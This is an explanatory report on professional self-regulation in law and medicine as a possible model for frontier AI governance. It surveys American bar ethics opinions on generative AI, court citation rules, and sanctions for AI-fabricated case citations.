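# Professional self-regulation as a rapid-response model for AI governance

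## What professional self-regulation is and how it differs from industry self-regulation

In professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation decide who may join it, write its rules of conduct and punish colleagues who break them, under powers that the state grants or leaves to them. Law and medicine are the standard examples. A profession in this sense is an occupation whose members need a licence, owe duties to clients and the public, and can lose the licence for misconduct. Industry self-regulation is a looser arrangement in which companies collectively set rules for themselves that may or may not have legal force.

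OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within one to two years the bodies that guide lawyers, doctors and several other professions had told members how they could use such tools, often by applying duties the members already had. By autumn 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry standards body for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The professions' quick response may suggest that these developers could govern themselves too, but the analogy is imperfect because most professional guidance governs people who use AI, while frontier governance concerns the companies that build it.

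### Entry, rules and discipline

A self-governing profession controls entry through the licence. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor who spent years observing licensing boards, defines a professional licence strictly in Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket takes aim at professional licensing in America* (2025). It is a privilege to work that government grants after months or years of training, and working without it is illegal. A certificate is weaker because people can legally work without one. For example, a doctor needs a medical licence to practise medicine but can treat skin without board certification in dermatology. Allensworth estimates that even under this narrow definition, about one in five American workers needs a licence. Each licence has a scope of practice, the set of acts that only its holders may legally perform, and much of the conflict over licensing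 is about what that scope should include.

The profession also writes and interprets rules of conduct. It often interprets them through ethics opinions, which are published, usually non-binding readings of how existing rules apply to a new situation. A committee can issue one without amending the rules, which makes ethics opinions the natural way to respond to a new technology.

Discipline is the power to penalise a practitioner formally, from a reprimand up to loss of the licence. It differs from a court's sanction, which applies only to the case before it. If a judge fines a lawyer for misleading the court, the lawyer can keep practising unless the licensing body also acts.

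### Associations and licensing bodies

Most of the best-known professional organisations do not hold these powers, though people often assume they do. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a professional association, a membership body that advises but cannot remove a licence. Lee Rawles, who hosts the ABA Journal's podcast, said in the Legal Talk Network interview that people write in asking the ABA to disbar someone, which it has no power to do. The New York State Bar Association (2026) published a notice that July to clear up the same confusion. The association is voluntary, and complaints about a New York lawyer should go to the committees of the state's Appellate Division, a court.

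The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts model rules of conduct, which are not binding until a jurisdiction adopts them. Its House of Delegates adopted a Model Code in August 1969, and most state and federal jurisdictions then did the same, according to the ABA's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct Preface*. In 1977 the ABA set up a commission to rethink the code, and six years of study and drafting produced the Model Rules. The ABA also reviews states' disciplinary systems. According to its *Lawyer and Judicial Discipline System Consultations*, a team visits at the invitation of the state's highest court or another agency and provides a confidential report. The court decides what to do with the report.

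Medicine divides the work in a similar way. The American Medical Association (AMA) has considered medical education and ethical standards its responsibility since its first meeting in 1847, according to McAneny and Crigger's *Toward More Effective Self-Regulation in Medicine*. State medical boards license and discipline doctors. Hospitals also use peer review, in which committees of physicians examine bad outcomes and can recommend that a colleague lose the right to practise there.

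The licensing body is whichever court, board or regulator has legal power to admit, discipline and exclude practitioners. Its name doesn't reliably identify it, since some states give this power over lawyers to an organisation with "bar" in its title. An association without that power can still be influential. The AMA's standards reshaped American medical schools in the early twentieth century, and a doctor cannot get a licence without attending medical school.

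### Why the state defers to experts

The economic case for this arrangement goes back to *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963). Sellers nearly always know more than buyers about how a product is made, which is harmless as long as buyers can tell what the product will do for them. Patients usually can't, because severe illness is too rare in one life for anyone to learn by trial and error, recovery is uncertain even with good treatment, and physicians understand the likely consequences of treatment far better than patients do. Patients therefore cannot fully enforce a standard of care and have to rely on trust.

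Arrow used this to explain why people expect doctors to behave differently from businessmen. When Arrow wrote, doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and patients expected advice about further treatment to be free of self-interest. Arrow called the word "profit" "a signal that denies the trust relations". Strict entry requirements also reduce patients' uncertainty about quality. Arrow saw alternatives to licensing. The state could certify some practitioners without excluding the rest, or do nothing. In Arrow's view, the choice should depend on how hard consumers find it to choose unaided and how bad the consequences of a mistake are.

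The sociologist William Goode offered an account of what might support trust in a profession. His *Community Within a Community* (1957) describes a profession as a community without territory. Its members share an identity, values and a technical language, generally stay for life, and select and train the next generation. The community has power over its members because colleagues control prestige, advancement and the licensing boards. Goode thought this control was necessary because clients bring problems they cannot solve themselves and are easy to exploit.

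Members accept discipline from their peers partly because the profession also protects them. Colleagues shield one another from outsiders' complaints that the profession considers inappropriate, and they take what Goode called a statistical view of errors of judgment, accepting that anyone will make some. On this theory, the fellow feeling that makes members accept discipline also gives their peers a reason to be lenient.

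### The case against

Critics have long replied that professions use these powers to protect their members' incomes and to protect members from the consequences of misconduct.

Arrow conceded that licensing restricts supply, raises the cost of care, and reserves to doctors some tasks that people with less training could do more cheaply. But he rejected the inference that doctors' wish for higher incomes explains the system. Existing practitioners would no doubt like fewer competitors, he argued, but the public pressure needed to restrict entry "must come from deeper causes". The Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* offers historical evidence against this reply, reporting that the best predictor of whether a state licensed an occupation was whether that occupation already had a trade association there. Cato is a libertarian think tank with a settled view of licensing,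 and the correlation does not establish motive, since occupations may organise for the same reasons that the public wants them regulated. Still, it suggests that much of the pressure for licensing came from organised practitioners.

The evidence on leniency is more direct. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* reports that Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings, interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, and found that boards kept outsiders from entering professions while protecting existing members. At the first meeting Allensworth attended, Tennessee's medical board heard a Memphis obstetrician's request for a new licence. The obstetrician had admitted to sex with 11 patients and had compensated them with prescriptions for drugs they could sell. The board gave the licence back, and members spoke of the shortage of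 doctors for poor patients in the city. Yet Allensworth told Legal Talk Network that in discussions of rules that kept new practitioners out, safety had come first and nobody had worried about shortages.

Peer review in hospitals has the same weakness. Weiss and Richman note in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* that under-reporting is unsurprising, because unpaid committee members must make career-ending decisions about classmates, friends and the colleagues who send them patients. Groups of doctors have also used peer review to drive out a competitor. One such case led to a $2.2 million settlement for the targeted physician, Timothy Patrick, and to a federal law that protects reviewers who act in good faith.

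Leniency and exclusion are hard to measure, and much of this evidence comes from one observer and concerns medicine. Much less is known about lawyers, whose disciplinary system is so closed that Allensworth could hardly observe it.

In a footnote, Arrow reports the economist Reuben Kessel's objection that entry requirements guarantee training but not that a practitioner keeps performing well as technology changes. For example, a licence from 1995 is weak evidence that its holder can supervise a language model.

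### How much of it is really "self"

The state keeps some authority over professions that regulate themselves. American lawyers are unusual in coming under the judicial branch. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* describe the profession as "largely self-governing" but say that ultimate authority over it rests largely with the courts. For other professions, a legislature passes a practice act and creates a board to administer it, typically under open-meetings laws. Allensworth regards the lawyers' version as more self-regulatory than the rest because the judges in charge are also lawyers. She told Legal Talk Network that courts have in effect given lawyers' regulation total immunity from antitrust law.

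"Total" is a slight overstatement. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to exempt a fee schedule for lawyers from antitrust law. According to Clark (2012), lawyers followed the schedule because they could be disciplined for departing from it and could count on rivals not to undercut them. The Justice Department has also challenged state authority over lawyers by proposing a rule that would make state disciplinary bodies wait while the department reviews complaints against its own lawyers. The New York City Bar Association has opposed the rule.

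The leading case on boards run by practitioners is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). North Carolina law made the dental board a state agency. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less. According to the opinion, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to consumers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during that period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

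The statute did not mention teeth whitening. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have had to approve. Instead, starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls, advising them to consider evicting the whitening kiosks. The board's consumer member took no part in the investigation. In response to the letters, the cheaper providers left the market.

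The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case. The board answered that as a state agency it was immune. By six votes to three the justices disagreed. Where active participants in a market control the body that regulates it, the body escapes federal antitrust law only if it acts under a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave active supervision some fixed content:

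- The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, beyond the procedure that led to it.
- The supervisor must have power to veto or change the decision.
- The state must actually decide; a mere possibility of supervision is insufficient.
- The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the law and created problems for the states. He argued that practitioners had staffed medical and dental boards since before the antitrust statutes existed, with good reason, because lay people lack the necessary expertise. He also objected that the majority's test considered only who sits on the board, though an industry can capture its regulator in many other ways. This second objection is fair, because the test can identify conflicts of interest that are evident from a board's membership but not subtler forms of influence.

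The ruling is also narrower than people sometimes assume. A state may leave its board unsupervised, but the board is then subject to antitrust law like anyone else. Antitrust law deals with shutting out competitors. A board that is too lenient with its own members doesn't restrain trade, so the ruling doesn't help the patients of the Memphis obstetrician.

### Lawsuits and loyalty

Fiduciary duties and malpractice liability partly make up for the limits of professional discipline. Haupt's *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* describes a legal framework for professional advice that includes both, along with licensing. Professionals owe clients fiduciary duties of loyalty (acting in the client's interest) and care (acting competently and diligently). A professional whose work falls below the profession's standard is also liable for malpractice, and the client can sue without a board's permission.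 The profession still influences these suits because its customary practice sets the standard. Weiss and Richman also note that the law keeps a hospital's peer review files out of malpractice suits.

Professionals still have these duties when they use AI. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot owes the client the same care as before. But Haupt thinks discipline is a poor fit when a system gives advice without supervision, because a machine-learning system will not respond to the threat of a penalty as a person can. Disciplining the programmers is conceivable, but the case for it weakens as the system's behaviour depends less on any particular programmer's choices. Haupt also warns that an AI ethics code tends to be difficult to enforce without a hard enforcement mechanism, and that competitors have challenged such codes in other fields as restraints on trade.

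### From a licensed person to a company with a promise

A lawyer has a named client, who can complain to the licensing body and sue. The lawyer's licence is personal, and losing it ends a career. A frontier AI developer that has published a safety pledge holds no professional licence that a board could revoke. Its pledge is voluntary, and no authority can enforce the pledge itself, though a regulator may be able to act under the law on deception if the pledge misleads customers.

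The justification also changes. Arrow's argument is about buyers who cannot judge what they are buying, and it partly applies to AI because few customers can assess a model's safety. But in the Legal Talk Network interview, Allensworth distinguished problems of information, which a certificate might solve, from harm to third parties, which it does not. Much of what people fear from frontier AI is harm to third parties. Someone injured in a cyberattack that a model helped to plan may never have been anyone's customer, so a duty of loyalty to clients would not protect them.

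The size of the body also matters. A state bar has thousands of members, most of whom will never meet the colleague under investigation. In an industry body with a handful of large developers, direct rivals and business partners would judge one another, which is a more severe form of the dental board's problem.

A supervised self-regulatory organisation falls between professional self-regulation and voluntary industry commitments. It is a private body whose rules legally bind its members and need a government agency's approval. The industry supplies the money and much of the expertise, while the agency can refuse a rule. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* was about state boards and does not directly govern such bodies, but its requirements for supervision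 are a good test of whether one is adequately supervised. Governments can also withdraw self-regulation. American auditors policed themselves until 2002, when Congress took the oversight of public-company audits away from them.

### Speed, convergence and enforcement

Three tests make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a state bar and an industry pledge.

Speed here means the time between the arrival of a new practice and a rule that people can follow, counted from November 2022 for AI in the professions. An ethics opinion that reinterprets an old duty can appear in months, whereas the ABA took six years to write its Model Rules. A profession can also act fast by skipping a check, as North Carolina's dentists did when they sent letters instead of making a rule that a commission would have reviewed.

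Convergence is the degree to which separate bodies impose the same duties in the same circumstances. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of convergence, particularly among American states that based their rules on the same ABA text. Two bar associations may both require "competence" and still disagree about whether a lawyer must tell the client that AI drafted the brief.

Assessing enforcement means identifying who was penalised for breaking the rule and who imposed the penalty. For professionals, this means counting discipline separately from court sanctions and malpractice awards, because only discipline affects the licence. For companies, it means checking whether an outside body can penalise them or stop conduct they want to continue.

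## How American bar associations wrote AI guidance

Bar committees wrote the first guidance on generative AI for American lawyers by applying existing rules to the new tools. The State Bar of California published its practical guidance on 16 November 2023, 351 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Florida's bar followed with an ethics opinion in January 2024, and Kentucky, Missouri and Pennsylvania had issued theirs by the end of May. The ABA published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, on 29 July 2024, 607 days after ChatGPT's release.

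These documents came from different kinds of bodies, but almost everything in the first wave was advisory. The ABA and the Pennsylvania Bar Association are professional associations, while the State Bar of California is a public corporation that licenses and regulates lawyers. New Jersey's guidelines came from the state's supreme court. The dates below come mainly from *AI Legal Regulation by State* (2026), a tracker that the legal-data company Vaquill compiled from the issuers' own documents.

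| Date | Step | Days since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | California: practical guidance | 351 |
| 19 January 2024 | Florida: Opinion 24-1 | 415 |
| 24 January 2024 | New Jersey: preliminary guidelines | 420 |
| 15 March 2024 | Kentucky: Opinion E-457 | 471 |
| 22 May 2024 | Pennsylvania: Joint Opinion 2024-200 | 539 |
| 29 July 2024 | ABA: Formal Opinion 512 | 607 |
| 1 November 2024 | North Carolina: 2024 Opinion 1 | 702 |
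| 24 November 2025 | Virginia: Opinion 1901, on fees only | 1,090 |
| 8 January 2026 | Colorado: additions to the conduct rules | 1,135 |
| 28 May 2026 | Florida: court rule on citations in filings | 1,275 |
| 30 September 2026 | California: statute on lawyers' use of AI | 1,400 |

### Was it rapid?

The European Union's AI Act is a natural benchmark for the ABA's speed. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) gives the final regulation's date as 13 June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three days after the ABA published Opinion 512, so the two took almost the same time after ChatGPT's release. But the Act took 1,198 days from the Commission's proposal, about twice as long as the ABA took from ChatGPT's release.

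Many of the Act's duties also did not apply when it entered into force, and some have since been postponed. LexBlog reports, for example, that member states now have until August 2027 instead of August 2026 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision.

The comparison still makes the ABA look better than it should. The AI Act is a law for a continent, and it puts binding duties, backed by fines, on companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them. Opinion 512 only advises one profession on using AI, so it isn't remarkable that it took half as long.

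### Why interpretation is quick

An ethics committee starts with broad standards that already bind every lawyer in the state, such as being competent, keeping confidences, and charging a reasonable fee. The committee works out what each standard requires of a lawyer who uses a chatbot, then publishes its conclusions. It needs no new legal power or legislative vote, and most committees don't need a court's approval either.

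Issuing AI guidance can take little work. In Louisiana, the general counsel of the state's supreme court wrote to the president of the state bar on 22 January 2024, on behalf of the justices, that the existing rules were "robust and broad enough" to cover AI in its current forms. The court promised to keep watching the issue and did nothing more. New York City's bar association saved effort by following the format of California's guidance in its August 2024 opinion.

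Florida's opinion opens with a warning that advisory ethics opinions are not binding, and the opinions from Kentucky, New Mexico and West Virginia have the same status. But the rules they interpret are binding, and Vaquill expects disciplinary panels to measure lawyers against their own state bar's guidance. A lawyer who ignores an opinion therefore risks discipline if the panel reads the rule as the opinion does.

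A committee can also interpret rules only for the people those rules cover. It can tell a lawyer to read an AI company's terms of service before entering client information, but it cannot tell the company to change them. Committees were able to respond quickly because they were interpreting duties that the profession had spent decades writing and enforcing. Frontier AI developers have no comparable code.

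### The six areas of Opinion 512

The ABA's Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility organised Opinion 512 around the Model Rules. Under Rule 1.1, competence means knowing what a particular tool can and cannot do before using it for a client, and keeping up as it changes. According to Justia's 50-state survey, *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, the committee also told lawyers not to rely on AI alone for legal advice or for tasks that need specialist expertise.

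The duty of confidentiality in Rule 1.6 covers what a lawyer types into an AI tool. Some AI companies store what users enter or train new models on it, so one client's information could reach strangers. A lawyer therefore has to find out how the tool handles data before entering any. The director of Minnesota's Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility, summarising the opinion in September 2024, advised that lawyers would need the client's informed consent to use many tools, and that standard wording in an engagement agreement would not count.

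Rule 1.4, on communication, requires the lawyer to tell the client about AI when its use matters to the work or the fee, though the committee accepted that many uses need no disclosure. Rules 3.1, 3.3 and 8.4(c), on candour to courts, require the lawyer to check every citation and quotation before filing. The risk was already known from *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which lawyers filed cases that ChatGPT had invented.

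The duty to supervise, under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, covers both people and AI tools. Managing lawyers should write an AI policy and make sure staff understand it. Lawyers are responsible for what the tools produce, just as they are for a paralegal's work. The sixth area is fees, under Rule 1.5.

### A five-hour task that takes one hour

Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and drafts a contract in five hours, for $1,500. With an AI tool, the same contract takes one hour, including the time spent checking the draft. A lawyer who bills by the hour may then charge only $300, and the client saves the full $1,200. Billing for the other four hours would be false because the lawyer didn't work them. North Carolina's opinion gives nearly the same example, in which a lawyer who works one hour may not bill for three.

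The lawyer may be able to pass on the cost of the tool. If the AI company charges $40 for the job, that could bring the bill to $340. Under Opinion 512, however, the lawyer must explain the charge before billing it. Kentucky requires the client to agree in advance, with written confirmation.

Now suppose the lawyer had always charged a flat $1,500 for this kind of contract. The rule against billing for unworked hours doesn't apply to a flat fee, so if the price stays the same, the lawyer's earnings rise from $300 to $1,500 an hour. The only limit is that the fee must be reasonable, and time is one of several factors in that judgment. The ABA's committee concluded that the time saved may make the old fee unreasonable, and that lawyers should consider lowering it. Under Kentucky's firmer opinion, lawyers must consider a reduction when AI cuts the time and effort.

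This gives lawyers a reason to change how they charge. The hourly lawyer loses $1,200 of revenue on each contract by adopting AI, while the flat-fee lawyer may lose nothing. A committee of the Illinois State Bar Association has suggested moving away from the billable hour as the dominant model.

### Virginia's different answer

Virginia's bar addressed flat fees for work done with AI. Under the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), keeping a flat or other non-hourly fee unchanged after adopting AI is "not per se unreasonable", but lawyers who bill by the hour must still charge only for the time they actually spend.

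The bar gave three reasons. A job that takes less time may demand more skill, because someone has to prompt the tool, catch its errors and know when to overrule it. Clients pay for results, which may improve. And the market may lower prices over time, so an ethics rule shouldn't force lawyers to give up every gain at once. The bar dismissed other readings, writing that "contrary views fail to appreciate the value of advancing technology". But it required lawyers to adequately explain the basis of the fee, and noted that a client may need more explanation when the lawyer spends far less time on the work.

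The Daily Record (2025) described Virginia's conclusion as importantly different from the ABA's. The difference is narrower than that suggests, because saying a fee "may be" unreasonable does not contradict saying it is not automatically unreasonable. The two opinions differ in how much weight they give the time saved. The ABA treats it as a reason to revisit the price, whereas Virginia's bar wrote that time should not be "the preeminent or determinative factor". A lawyer who keeps charging $1,500 for the contract can therefore defend the fee much more easily under Virginia's opinion than under the ABA's.

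The argument from skill is stronger for difficult work than for a routine contract that the tool drafts almost correctly the first time. The argument from the market is awkward for a profession that justifies its licence partly by clients' inability to judge legal work, since those clients may also struggle to tell when a price should have fallen. Critics who think professions protect members' incomes will notice that Virginia's bar resolved the doubt in favour of lawyers. But the ban on billing for saved hours costs lawyers money, and every bar that has addressed the question seems to accept it.

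Court approval added four months to Virginia's process. The bar filed its petition on 24 July 2025, and the court approved the opinion on 24 November 2025. Vaquill found no statement of what legal effect the approval has.

### How far the states agreed

Observers disagree about whether American guidance is consistent. Vaquill writes that "the wording barely changes" across a dozen of the opinions. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* found many of the same rules in Opinion 512 as in earlier guidance. By contrast, Briefly's *Why state bars are struggling to keep pace with AI* describes approaches so varied that a lawyer working across state lines may face conflicting standards or none.

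Eight documents from November 2023 to February 2025 allow a rough test. Based on summaries by Justia and Vaquill, the table shows how many of Opinion 512's six duties each document covers and answers three narrower questions about it. Candour counts as covered if the lawyer must check AI output for accuracy, and supervision if the lawyer must oversee either staff or the tool. "Not mentioned" means that neither summary mentions the point, though the full document may cover it.

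| Document | Duties covered, of six | Telling the client or getting consent | Telling the court | Time that AI saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (2023) | 6 | Consider telling the client | Not mentioned | No hourly charge for it |
| Florida (2024) | 6 | Consent advised before a third party's tool receives confidential information | Not mentioned | No inflated hours |
| New Jersey (2024) | 4 | Tell a client who asks, or who needs to know to make an informed decision | Conduct rules do not require it | Not directly addressed |
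| Kentucky (2024) | 6 | Not for routine research, unless the client pays for the AI or the work is outsourced | Follow the court's rules | Must consider a lower fee |
| Pennsylvania (2024) | 5 | Explain the tool and seek consent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| North Carolina (2024) | 6 | Not for ordinary tasks; consent before delegating substantive ones | Not mentioned | No hourly charge for it |
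| Texas (2025) | 5 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No hourly charge for it |
| Oregon (2025) | 6 | Consent before client information enters an open model | Not mentioned | No inflated hours |

The eight documents cover nearly the same topics. Counting each of the six duties once per document, they cover 44 of a possible 48. All eight include confidentiality, accuracy and supervision. New Jersey's omits competence and fees, Pennsylvania's omits fees, and Texas's omits communication.

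The guidance agrees closely on checking citations but little on telling clients about AI use. The rules differ, for example, for a lawyer who has an AI tool draft most of a brief, enters nothing confidential, and checks every line. In Pennsylvania, the lawyer should have explained the tool and sought the client's consent. In North Carolina, the duty depends on whether drafting the brief counts as a substantive task. A New Jersey lawyer doesn't have to disclose the use unless the client asks or needs the information to make a decision, and a California lawyer should consider disclosing it. Michigan's state bar, which is not among the eight, requires no disclosure in this case. On fees, only Kentucky's document goes beyond requiring lawyers to bill their hours honestly and also requires them to consider charging less.

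Fewer states lack AI guidance for lawyers now than in 2025. Justia's survey found no official guidance in Alabama, Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma or Washington. By October 2026, Vaquill listed a bar or court document addressed to lawyers in each of the nine.

Vaquill confirmed neither a bar opinion nor a court rule in seven states (Idaho, Maine, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, Wisconsin and Wyoming), though it warns that its search was not exhaustive. If only official guidance for practising lawyers counts, the number of states without any rises to about fifteen. Delaware, Indiana and Iowa have AI policies for judges and court staff; Hawaii, Kansas and Tennessee have only committees or a report; and Maryland and South Dakota seem to have only informal material. Lawyers in all fifteen still owe the ordinary duties of competence, confidentiality and candour,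 so the lack of specific guidance makes less practical difference than it might appear to.

### Where the agreement came from

The states' guidance is probably similar because most states based their conduct rules on the ABA's Model Rules, so committees that worked separately were reading much the same text. California, Florida, Kentucky, Missouri and Pennsylvania covered the same ground as the ABA's Opinion 512 but could not have copied it, because they all published first. Missouri's opinion goes through the state's own versions of the Model Rules on competence, confidentiality, candour, fairness to opponents and supervision.

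Committees also read one another's work. New York City borrowed California's format, and the District of Columbia and Oregon both cited a Stanford finding that general-purpose models gave invented answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. Whether the committees inherited their shared positions or copied them from each other, eight matching documents are much weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be.

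Fees are a good test of the theory, and there shared text did not produce shared answers. Virginia's fee rule has the same eight factors as the ABA's, but its bar gave saved time less weight than the ABA did. California and Texas prohibit "unconscionable" fees, a looser standard than the ABA's "unreasonable", yet both reach the common answer on hourly billing. They hardly needed the Model Rules for that, since charging for hours nobody worked is dishonest under any fee rule. The same is probably true of citing cases that don't exist.

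The committees chose the same topics because they all drew on the Model Rules. But those rules leave some questions to judgment, such as when a client is "reasonably informed", and barely cover others. No Model Rule specifies whether a lawyer should tell a court that software helped write a brief, and the states have diverged most on this question.

### From advice to binding rules

In January 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court amended the state's Rules of Professional Conduct to make clear that using AI does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities and that a violation resulting from its use can lead to discipline. The amendment has more authority than an ethics opinion because it comes from the court that controls the licence. But the new language is in an introductory paragraph and in comments, which normally explain a lawyer's duties rather than create them, and it requires no new AI-specific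 step from Colorado's lawyers.

Courts set more definite duties in their own filing rules. Since February 2026, the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals has required a responsible person to verify any AI-generated part of a filing. Without that verification, a party can lose the right to argue the issue. Connecticut's rule, in effect since 23 June, covers evidence as well as citations, and a party that violates it can lose the whole case. New York's courts adopted Part 161, which, according to NY Daily Record (2026), requires anyone who plans to use AI to understand its capabilities and limits and to keep fictitious authorities out of every submission.

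Florida's rule is the simplest. The state's local courts had been issuing their own orders on AI. In February, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) complained that judges should not have to work out whether cited cases exist, and noted that the state supreme court had already added a warning about generative AI to the comments on four conduct rules. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the chief justice called the local orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created.

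In case No. SC2026-0673, decided on 28 May, the court replaced the patchwork with a one-line rule under which everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule also applies to people without lawyers. A judge who finds a violation can, after notice and a hearing, impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

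The operative text never mentions AI, so nobody has to prove how a false citation arose. It also lacks the phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge", which limits the signer's promise that there are good grounds for the document. An honest mistake therefore appears to breach the rule, though judges may choose not to punish it.

The court acted on its own motion and gave 18 days' notice. It invited comments only after adopting the rule, with a deadline of 11 August. *A Positive Step* (2026) points out that the decision did not alter the Rules Regulating The Florida Bar, the state's code of conduct for lawyers. The penalties are court sanctions rather than professional discipline.

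Bar associations have continued to interpret lawyers' duties alongside the new rules. In May 2026, Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) addressed what a lawyer must do when an opponent files unchecked AI output. The draft considers whether competence and diligence require the lawyer to find the errors and alert the court, and when the lawyer must report the opponent for discipline, duties that would give opposing lawyers a role in enforcement.

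### Florida and California on disclosure

The day it adopted the citation rule, Florida's supreme court also barred the state's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure requirements. Illinois's supreme court has a policy that disclosure of AI use should not be required in pleadings, and North Dakota's courts do not require disclosure merely because someone used AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas, by contrast, requires a notice of AI use on the first page of the brief.

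California has gone further than any of them. Its new statute (text in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026) requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose it to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". The statute sets no minimum, so on its face a lawyer who used AI to tidy two paragraphs has the same duty as one who used it to write the whole brief. The requirement, which Florida's courts may not impose, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

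The statute also bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to AI. They may not enter confidential information into a system that people outside their control can access, and they must take reasonable steps to verify what the system produces. A responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation in a filing. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* called the bill the first of its kind in the country and reported that both chambers had passed it unanimously.

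The State Bar of California had begun work on binding rules before the bill's sponsor turned to AI. On 22 August 2025, the state's supreme court directed it to consider moving its 2023 guidance into the conduct rules. The court also asked about agentic AI, which LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes as systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention. In March 2026, nearly seven months later, the bar's ethics committee approved draft changes to the comments on six rules. In California, the comments are not themselves a basis for discipline.

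The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) became milder after the first round of public comment. The first draft required lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output. The second, opened for comment in June, requires them to exercise professional judgment about inputs and outputs, and its express duty to verify covers cited authorities. The first draft also required lawyers to give clients enough information to make informed decisions whenever AI posed a significant risk or materially affected the work, while the second asks lawyers to evaluate what they need to communicate. The duty to check citations before filing did not change.

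California's legislators moved faster than its State Bar. LegiScan's *CA SB574* (2026) shows that the bill spent 2025 assigned to housing and local government committees. It seems to have become a bill about lawyers only when its author, Senator Thomas Umberg, amended it on 5 January 2026, and the governor signed it 268 days later. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments to the conduct rules as open for comment again until 12 January 2027, eleven days after the statute takes effect.

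## How American courts and bar regulators punished AI-fabricated citations

Before California's bar published its AI guidance, American courts had punished lawyers for presenting AI-invented cases and quotations as real. On 22 June 2023, 204 days after ChatGPT's release, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*.

The two lawyers represented a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions involving AI hallucinations, their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT to oppose the airline's motion to dismiss. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had told one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, that one of these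 cases was real. When Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of these later statements. He also made them write to their client and to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He didn't need an AI rule to do this, because under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law.

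Castel attached one of the fake cases to the ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal research services, then added the fake case's full text to their databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days.

Some judges wanted a specific rule anyway and issued standing orders, which apply to all of a judge's cases. On 30 May 2023, while *Mata* was pending, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had not drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. A week later, Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified their citations.

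The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a rule much like Starr's for lawyers and for people representing themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2026) reports that the court decided against it. The court thought existing rules were sufficient, which was a reasonable view on accuracy, since Rule 11 already covers a lawyer who cites an invented case. A certificate mainly reminds people to check and makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they didn't know.

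### From a false citation to a suspended licence

The case of Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, went through every stage of enforcement. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit Wilson had filed for a security company. Wilson filed a brief opposing the request. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases cited in the brief did not exist.

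The judge could not find them either and gave Wilson until September to produce them. Wilson submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a contempt hearing, Wilson first offered three other cases with similar names, then admitted under questioning to having used AI. In October 2025 the court imposed a $7,500 penalty and required Wilson to send the order to the client and the local bar association, among others.

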